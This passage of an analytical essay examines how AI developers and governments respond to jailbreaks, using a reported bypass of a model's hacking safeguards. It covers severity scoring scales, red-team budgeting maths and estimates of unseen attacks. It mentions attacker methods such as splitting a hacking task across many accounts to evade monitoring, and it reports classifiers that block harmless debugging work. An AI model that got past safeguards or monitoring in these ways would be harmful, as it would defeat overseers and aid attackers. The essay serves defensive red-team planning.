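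The administration could have made a better argument from the speed of the discovery. Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards within two days of the release, so their bypass might have been one of many. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* makes the related point that if people could easily jailbreak the safeguards, Fable 5 might pose risks that would be large enough to justify intervention if they arose in other industries.

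How much a quickly discovered bypass reveals depends on which part of the safeguards failed. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Anthropic's view, every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June reached the margin or slightly beyond it, but not the core harmful behaviour.

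If that is right, a minor bypass is weak evidence that a dangerous one exists. A wider margin also gives testers more harmless behaviour to unlock and report, so reported jailbreaks may increase even as dangerous help becomes harder to get. But Anthropic decides where the margin ends, and the administration did not have to accept the company's judgement.

While Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS called the severity of the bypass unresolved and blamed the lack of an established process for settling such disputes. It proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models. The agencies would then judge how many kinds of request it unlocks, whether it works in long agentic tasks, how dangerous the resulting help is and how many people could obtain the technique.

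The public accounts do not distinguish between whether the bypass worked and whether it gave attackers something new, and only the latter would support a recall. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". The agency may have confirmed only that the bypass worked, or it may have confirmed both.

CNAS also points to an earlier result that attracted much less attention. According to its reading of Anthropic's documentation, the UK's AISI jailbroke Fable 5 in single exchanges within hours, before the launch, and extended the technique to longer agentic tasks within days. Anthropic did not count this as a universal jailbreak, but the technique sounds broader than the bypass Moussouris describes. A person close to Anthropic said the government still raised no objection to the release.

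If officials had considered only the danger, the institute's result should have worried them at least as much as Amazon's. That they treated the two differently is the best evidence of anchoring in the case, but they may have had a good reason, such as a belief that Anthropic had dealt with the earlier problem.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested the original and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, so its approval of the original safeguards would be significant. But this account comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the assessment and gave no test results.

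### The fix and its price

Anthropic worked with the government on the classifier that now blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. When the classifier misses it, Anthropic expects the answer to be too vague to help an attacker. The experiment by Peng and colleagues suggests that such a classifier would also stop close variations, but Anthropic published no block rate for other techniques.

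The classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, which then go to the weaker Opus 4.8. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* measured the effect by running its APEX benchmarks on the original and restored versions.

| Type of task | Fable 5 in June | Fable 5 after its return |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting software systems | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Debugging from records of a running system | 69.7% | 50.3% |
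| Professional services work as an agent | 43.6% | 43.3% |

The first two rows make up Mercor's software engineering benchmark, on which Fable 5's average fell from 65.5% to 54.8%. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%, so Fable 5 lost slightly more than half its lead. Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier. The drop was concentrated in debugging, which fits that explanation, but other changes between the two versions could also have contributed.

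Moussouris had argued in June that any attempt to fix the behaviour would only make the model worse for defence. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she wrote that this had happened and that attackers had kept using other models. Mercor's results support her claim about the harm to honest users. She also expects other US developers to make their safeguards too sensitive so that the government doesn't single them out. If they do, Amazon's report would influence priorities well beyond Anthropic.

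The drawback may lessen with time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update to the biology classifier that cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. The company has said it will refine the hacking classifier too.

The fix looks even stranger given the list of uses that Anthropic published after restoring Fable 5. The list classes debugging and repairing simple or known flaws as benign, and finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk. So by the company's account, the new classifier blocks additional harmless work to stop a technique that unlocked only routine defensive work. The severity scale that Anthropic drafted afterwards gives the lowest rating to jailbreaks with no capability gain.

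The suspension, rather than the danger from attackers, therefore explains why Anthropic gave this bypass such a high priority. In the model by Hoelzemann and colleagues, working on the bypass was the known project, and its value included getting Anthropic's best public model back on sale. This gave the company good reason to work on the bypass first, even if it thought an unseen attack was more dangerous.

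Anthropic had argued from the start that the bypass was minor, but the government's order made it urgent. This differs from the ordinary streetlight effect because the urgency came from neither convenience nor the company's own view of attackers.

### Displaced work and other motives

Nobody has published what other red-team work, if any, Anthropic put off in June to deal with the bypass. The company spent more than two weeks reviewing the report with the government and its partners, and sent senior technical staff to Washington. It also began setting up a team to monitor, around the clock, its main channels for jailbreak reports. That team should speed up the response to reported jailbreaks, but it can't find unreported ones by monitoring those channels.

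Still, the search for worse attacks evidently continued, though perhaps with fewer people. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before the launch. At the end of June, it said that expert researchers were still attacking the model and had found no universal jailbreak.

The suspension cut short at least one outside search for bypasses, the tests run by 0DIN. The response to one reported bypass may therefore have delayed the discovery of others. The suspension also kept attackers from using the model, so its net effect on safety is hard to judge.

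It is also unclear how much the bypass influenced the government. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. His source was anonymous, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the subject when they discussed the jailbreak and the export controls. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had also damaged officials' trust by widening access to Mythos.

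These reports would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which was available only to selected partners and had fewer safeguards. They would also weaken the case for anchoring, because officials who already wanted controls may have used the bypass as an opportunity to impose them without thinking it was the worst threat.

The terms for lifting the controls were broad too. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. None is specific to Amazon's technique. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change.

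Officials may also have had intelligence about attackers that they could not reveal. According to Just Security, the government does not publish letters of the kind it used against Anthropic, and Anthropic said the letter it received gave no specific details of the national security concern. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that the administration reportedly completed its framework for advanced models in early August but declined to publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether officials, before acting on a reported jailbreak, now compare it with what other models can already do.

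## How to divide red-team effort between seen and unseen attacks

A developer has to decide which known jailbreaks to fix first and how much time to keep for finding others. Severity scales help rank the fixes. How much time to spend searching depends on what hasn't been found yet, which is much harder to estimate.

### Scoring a known jailbreak

When Fable 5 returned after its suspension, Anthropic published a draft four-axis Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the partners working on it.

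| Axis | What it measures | Scores high | Scores low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Speeds up experts a lot, with severe consequences | Gives help that other tools or models already offer |
| Breadth | How many hacking tasks the technique works on | Many targets and types of attack | A single software flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and prompting skill a working attack takes | Works on the first or second try | Needs skilled prompting and many retries |
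| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Already public | Takes months of specialist work, or only a trusted reporter knows it |

Assessors add the four scores and convert the total into a level from CJS-0 (none) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level represents several times more danger than the one below.

If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however public or easy it is. Otherwise, assessors cannot lower the calculated level, but they may raise it if they think the formula underestimates the risk, for example because the model revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software or because no quick fix exists.

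A minimum makes it harder for a developer to understate the severity of a jailbreak of its own model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers listen to Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, but dispute how severe its findings are and set their own timetables for updates. The minimum is only a partial remedy, because a developer can still choose low scores on the separate axes. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent standards body to maintain the scale.

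Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would provide no capability gain and would rate CJS-0.

A jailbreak's rating can therefore fall without any change in the model's behaviour. It can also rise, because a technique that unlocks no unusual capability in today's model may still work on a much more capable one next year. Developers would need to rescore old jailbreaks for every new model.

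### What the score favours

Scoring jailbreaks on discoverability favors public ones. If every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, an expert group's hypothetical private technique might score 4 for capability gain, 4 for breadth, 1 for ease and 0 for discoverability, a total of 9. A hypothetical public technique that scores 2, 2, 4 and 4 on the same axes totals 12, so it ranks higher despite having half the score for capability gain.

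This scoring makes sense for deciding what to fix today, but the total is a poor guide to which attackers could do the most damage. Two of the four axes give lower scores to techniques that require skill, which expert attackers have. Assessors are allowed to raise the private jailbreak's level, but they could do so only if they knew the jailbreak existed.

Assessors can't score an attack that nobody has found, except by imagining one and guessing all four numbers. A red team that plans its next search by working down a list of scored jailbreaks will only look near attacks it has already seen.

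CNAS's proposed scale also gives weight to how many people can obtain a jailbreak. Unlike Anthropic's, it has a separate axis for whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long agentic task. CNAS then matches the response to the severity, from an ordinary patch to identity checks or withdrawal of the model. It also suggests that the government help secure the systems that attackers are likely to target. This would protect those systems against unseen jailbreaks too, which a patch for one technique would not do.

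In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed its own scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as similar to CVSS, with grades for capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond to the first three of Anthropic's axes. A scale with only those three would rate the invented private jailbreak above the public one, by 9 to 8. It would therefore better measure what an attacker could do with a jailbreak, but it would be a worse guide to which one to fix first.

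Resilient Cyber warns developers not to repeat the mistakes that security teams made with CVSS. US federal agencies used CVSS scores for years to set patch deadlines, but CISA has since replaced that system with the SSVC decision framework. CVSS scores don't show whether attackers can reach a flaw. A jailbreak's severity likewise depends on where the model is deployed. The same technique is much more dangerous on an agent with access to a company's live systems than on a customer service chatbot.

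### A worked example of a red-team budget

Suppose a red team has 100 working days. It spends x days on known attacks and the rest searching for unseen ones. All the numbers in this example are invented. If the team did nothing, known attacks would cause 0.7 units of harm. There is also a 10% chance that an unseen attack will cause a loss of 20 units, which is an expected loss of 2. The team wants to prevent as much expected harm as possible, so it maximises

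0.7(1 − e^(−0.1x)) + 2(1 − e^(−0.02(100 − x)))

where e is about 2.718. Both terms have diminishing returns. Each day on known attacks removes about 10% of the harm they would still cause, while each day of searching removes about 2% of the remaining expected loss from unseen attacks.

At the best split, one more day would prevent the same amount of harm on either side:

0.07e^(−0.1x) = 0.04e^(−0.02(100 − x))

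Taking logarithms gives

x = (ln(0.07/0.04) + 2) / 0.12 ≈ 21

The team should therefore spend about 21 days on known attacks and 79 on the search. This split prevents 2.20 units of harm, compared with 1.96 for an equal split and 0.70 for working only on known attacks.

Known attacks are a good place to start because the work is quick. The first day on them prevents about 0.07 units of harm, compared with about 0.04 for the first day of searching for unseen attacks, even though unseen attacks account for almost three times as much expected harm. But after 21 days the team has removed 88% of the harm known attacks would cause, so more work on them would achieve little.

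Other assumptions give different answers.

| Assumptions | Best number of days on known attacks |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 21 |
| Searching is ten times less productive (0.002 instead of 0.02) | 30 |
| The chance of the large loss is 1%, not 10% | 41 |
| Known attacks are slow to fix (0.02 instead of 0.1) | 24 |
| The chance is 1% and known attacks are slow to fix | 81 |

Cutting the chance of the large loss to 1% makes the search for unseen attacks worth a tenth as much, but shifts only about 19 days of work to known attacks. After those extra days, the team has fixed nearly everything it knows about, so searching is still the better use of its remaining time.

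The time spent on known attacks rises to 81 days when they are also slow to fix, because they remain worth working on for much longer. At the slower rate, 41 days would remove only a little over half of their harm. Slow fixes make little difference when the chance of the large loss is 10%, because a day of searching for unseen attacks is then worth more from the start. The team still spends only 24 days on known attacks in that case.

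A developer can quickly block close variations of a familiar prompt, but an attack spread over many accounts may require a new monitoring system. If many attacks need such slow fixes, a team could be justified in spending most of its time on them, even if nobody suspected a streetlight effect.

The chance of a large loss is the hardest number to estimate, but in this example a wrong estimate makes only a modest difference. If the team assumes 1% when the true chance is 10%, or 10% when it is 1%, it prevents about 6% less expected harm than it could have. The team also doesn't need to find the exact best split, since under the original numbers, spending anywhere from 15 to 30 days on known attacks comes within 1.5% of the best result.

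The formula leaves out the fact that a good fix for a known attack can also stop related unseen ones, which makes work on known attacks more valuable. It also greatly overestimates what the last few days of a search achieve when the search would miss a whole type of attack however long it lasted. The balance is also different for a model as weak as the DeepSeek model Struppek and colleagues tested, because an unseen attack would add little harm until the developer fixed the public one.

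### Estimating what two teams missed

A developer can estimate how many jailbreaks are still unfound by having two teams search separately and comparing their results. Suppose one team finds 40 jailbreaks, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it found the same share of all the jailbreaks there are, its own 30 finds are 30% of the total:

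40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams found 58 different jailbreaks (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 are still unseen.

The same calculation could estimate how many malicious operations escape both monitoring and outside partners. Software engineers have used it since 1992 to estimate how many defects remain in a document or program after review. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) describes how it helps them decide whether to continue reviewing. If the reviewers mostly find different defects, many others probably remain.

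With so few shared finds, the estimate is rough. A common correction for small numbers, which *Context Engineering* (2026) applies to reviews of AI-assisted work, adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

(40 + 1)(30 + 1) / (12 + 1) − 1 ≈ 97

The usual 95% interval around this figure is about 65 to 129 jailbreaks, so about 7 to 71 could still be unseen. In *Context Engineering*'s example, one reviewer found 12 problems and the other found none. The corrected formula gives a total of 12, which implies that none remain, but a reviewer who finds nothing provides no evidence about what the other missed.

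### Why similar teams give false comfort

The calculation assumes that one team is no more likely to find a jailbreak just because the other team found it. Teams that read the same papers and copy the same hobbyists break this assumption. Their finds overlap more than those of independent teams would, which makes the estimate too low.

Suppose that 100 jailbreaks exist but both teams look only among the 50 that resemble public ones. If one team finds 40 of those 50 and the other finds 30, they will have about 24 in common. The formula then gives an estimated total of 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The teams have found 46 between them, so the estimate implies that they missed four, but they actually missed 54.

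Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on a case where the total number of actions was known. Programs replayed the recorded work of AI agents while Theodoro repeatedly interrupted the systems that delivered the logs, so some actions were missing from the records. Theodoro then estimated the total from the records that remained.

Estimates made by comparing two logs that had failed at the same time were too low by 54 actions on average, and their 95% intervals contained the true number in only 10 of 277 usable runs. Comparing the logs with a different kind of record, the state of the system after the agents had finished, gave intervals that contained the true number in 250 of the same runs. The estimates from the two logs alone also looked more precise, with a typical interval less than four actions wide, compared with about 24 when the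 system's final state was used.

A developer would probably get a better estimate from two different kinds of team, such as prompt specialists and malware analysts, than from two teams of prompt specialists. Automated red teams need the same variety. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, reports a test in which a language model wrote three versions of the same program. Combining them gave only 43% of the benefit that independent versions would have given. Two automated attackers built on the same model may likewise miss the same attacks.

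*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own work. Claude models wrote the instructions for a system of agents, then audited them until the ninth round found no faults. According to the paper, this result showed only that the instructions were consistent from that model family's point of view.

If a developer suspects that its teams are too similar, it can calculate how much this would change its estimate of unseen jailbreaks. If the odds that the second team finds a jailbreak are twice as high when the first team found it, the estimate doubles from 42 to 84. Theodoro tried a similar allowance after seeing the results. When it allowed the odds to be up to 1.5 times as high, the interval contained the true number in 271 of the 277 runs. Developers don't know the true number, so "twice as high" would be a guess, but reporting a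 range of 42 to 84 is more honest than reporting only 42.

Errors in matching the teams' finds can make the estimate too high or too low. If the teams describe some jailbreaks differently and the developer recognises only 8 of the 12 they share, the estimated total rises from 100 to 150. Ecologists have the same problem when they identify animals from genetic samples. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that a laboratory error can create a "ghost" animal that nobody ever catches again, which makes the population look too large.

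Theodoro found the opposite error when matching actions by their effects. Different actions with the same effect were mistaken for one action appearing in two logs, which overstated the overlap. Both errors can occur with jailbreaks, since two texts with no words in common may use the same trick, and two similar role-plays may get past different safeguards. The developer should decide what counts as the same jailbreak before seeing the lists.

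Researchers have checked the method on software by planting defects. *"Not Used Elsewhere"* describes two experiments in which professionals inspected documents that each contained a known number of defects, between 15 and 29. A developer could run a similar test with jailbreaks it has kept secret. If a team rediscovers only five of 20, the developer knows it is missing a lot, even if both teams' lists look reassuringly similar. But this would test the team only on jailbreaks that somebody had already found.

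### Starting from the attacker's goal

The two-team estimate may suggest that something is missing, but a red team can't use it to decide where to look. For that, the developer needs hypotheses about attackers that are specific enough that a test could count against them. "State groups probably have better jailbreaks" is too vague. A red team could test a more specific hypothesis, such as "A group with ten stolen accounts and two weeks can get this model to do most of the work of a network break-in without our monitoring connecting the accounts."

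Testers who work from a goal and a budget are also more likely to consider methods that wouldn't appear in a collection of jailbreaks, such as buying access from a criminal service.

Developers already do some of this. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how they identify, analyse and quantify threats, usually with advice from subject experts and mainly to decide which dangerous abilities to test for. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member company has published a safety framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. This is evidence that developers think about expert attackers, but not that they use the same analysis to decide which jailbreaks to look for.

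Researchers have proposed tying tests more closely to threats. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) starts with ways a model could contribute to a cyberattack, derives test tasks from each one, and uses the results to argue that the risk is acceptable. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) recommends more realistic models of how attackers behave and measures of cost. Both papers are mainly about what AI models can do, but the same approach would work for safeguards. Testers would check whether a jailbreak works, whether a particular attacker could afford it, and whether that attacker would prefer it to the alternatives.

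### Letting experts attempt the whole task

A subject expert can spot a useful answer that a prompt specialist or an automated grader would overlook, and can tell when a detailed answer is useless. The need for expertise also affects severity, since Anthropic's scale lowers the score for capability gain if the model produces many possible answers and the attacker must be an expert to pick out the good ones.

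Testing complete hacking tasks is a documented practice, and outside companies ran some of these tests before Fable 5's release. But the rules of Anthropic's bounties limited the use of other models. One proposal goes further by giving an expert a realistic goal, several models and a budget, and letting the expert decide when to use each model.

This kind of test would measure how much the safeguards slow down the whole project. The developer could give another expert the same task without the protected model and compare the results. If both take three weeks, the protected model was little help, even if the expert who used it jailbroke it on the first day.

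Testing with experts is also expensive, and a few experts make a small sample. For some weapons a complete test is impossible, because nobody should build the weapon to check a model's instructions. Testers would have to use harmless substitutes, which may leave out the steps where real attackers fail.

### Keeping one team away from public attacks

A developer could also keep one team unaware of public jailbreaks and give it only the attacker's goal. This is a proposal rather than a documented practice. The best evidence for it is the laboratory experiment by Hoelzemann and colleagues, in which showing people one fairly good option sharply reduced their chance of finding the best one. The private exploit developers RAND studied also seemed to find different flaws than the public did.

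Most experienced jailbreakers already know the famous techniques, so the developer would have to recruit people such as fraud investigators, malware analysts or biologists and teach them how the model works without showing them example jailbreaks. They would waste some time rediscovering old attacks. But a jailbreak they find without help suggests that an expert attacker who never visits a forum might find it too.

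Such a team would also improve the two-team estimate, since its finds would depend less on the regular team's. But its members might be worse at jailbreaking and find very little. If they found nothing, it could be because the safeguards are strong or because the team is weak. The developer could find out which by testing the same people on an older model with known weaknesses.

Some attacks that one developer has never seen are already known to another. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing*, the forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. Developers already share information this way, and it may be the easiest way for them to learn about attacks they haven't seen, but it doesn't help with attacks that no member has noticed.

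### Writing predictions down

After an incident, people can easily believe they had expected it. A red team can guard against this by recording its predictions, with probabilities and deadlines, before it decides how to spend its time. Outside researchers have also made predictions publicly. For example, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack might happen. Using such predictions to set red-team priorities is still a proposal.

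The Brier score of a prediction is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one analyst gives an 80% chance that within six months investigators will catch someone splitting a hacking task across ten or more accounts, and another gives 30%. If it happens, they score 0.04 and 0.49. One prediction is weak evidence of who forecasts better, but after 50 the developer would have some idea whose hypotheses to spend more time on.

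Judging predictions by later incidents can also mislead, because a correct prediction about attackers who escape notice will look wrong. *SoK* found no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to AI agents, although incidents confirm that attackers have used them. Attackers may not yet use AI at scale, or they may use it in ways that the public catalogues of flaws don't capture, and the review doesn't settle which. Whoever makes a prediction should therefore say what evidence would exist if it were true, and someone should check that the developer's monitoring could detect that evidence.

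*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* predicts that if capable attackers are saving jailbreaks, the strongest attacks should appear only after much better models come out. Developers could partly test this by trying newly caught attacks on older models with the safeguards of the time. If an attack works on a model from a year earlier, somebody could have been saving it, though the attacker may also have found it only recently. If strong new attacks never work on older models, attackers are less likely to have saved them.

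### When a hypothesis has had its chance

Critics can object that unseen attackers can be used to justify any budget. Nobody can prove that they don't exist, and careful attackers would leave no trace, so a lack of incidents seems to support the theory as well as incidents would. The budget example has the same problem, because raising the imagined loss from 20 units to 200 cuts the best number of days on known attacks from 21 to 2, and raising it to 2,000 cuts the number to zero.

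The objection is right about vague hypotheses. Resilient Cyber cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that no finite set of AI guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. Some unseen jailbreak therefore always exists, so its existence alone is no reason to spend more this year than last. A useful hypothesis has to specify who could find the jailbreak, with what resources and for what purpose.

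Developers can test hypotheses of that kind and drop them. Suppose a team gives a 10% chance that a certain weakness exists, and plans a search that would find it 80% of the time if it did. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%

In the budget example, a fall from 10% to 2% after one fair test raises the best number of days on known attacks from 21 to about 35, which leaves fewer days for testing the hypothesis. A second, independent search with no result would lower the probability to about 0.4%, and the hypothesis would then warrant much less attention.

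A failed search lowers the chance that a weakness exists, but the size of the drop depends on how good the search was. If the search would find an existing weakness only 20% of the time, a failure lowers the chance from 10% to about 8%. A team could therefore protect a favourite hypothesis by running weak tests, or drop one it is tired of by exaggerating how good the search was. The team can estimate beforehand how likely a search is to find a weakness by checking how often the same testers find ones that the developer has planted or already knows about but has kept secret.

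Even a failed search can produce a useful number, such as the minimum cost of random search in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. If an attacker would likely earn far less than the cheapest known method costs, the developer can give that attacker a lower priority until testers find a cheaper method.

Testing can show that an attack is feasible, but not that anyone is using it. A developer can also test only the attacks its staff and advisers think of. It could set aside a small, fixed share of red-team time for searches with no particular hypothesis, and decide the size of that share before anyone proposes catastrophic scenarios.

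Work on known attacks needs a limit too, since a team could spend all 100 days blocking new wordings of an old jailbreak. Before starting either kind of work, the team should write down what result would make it stop.
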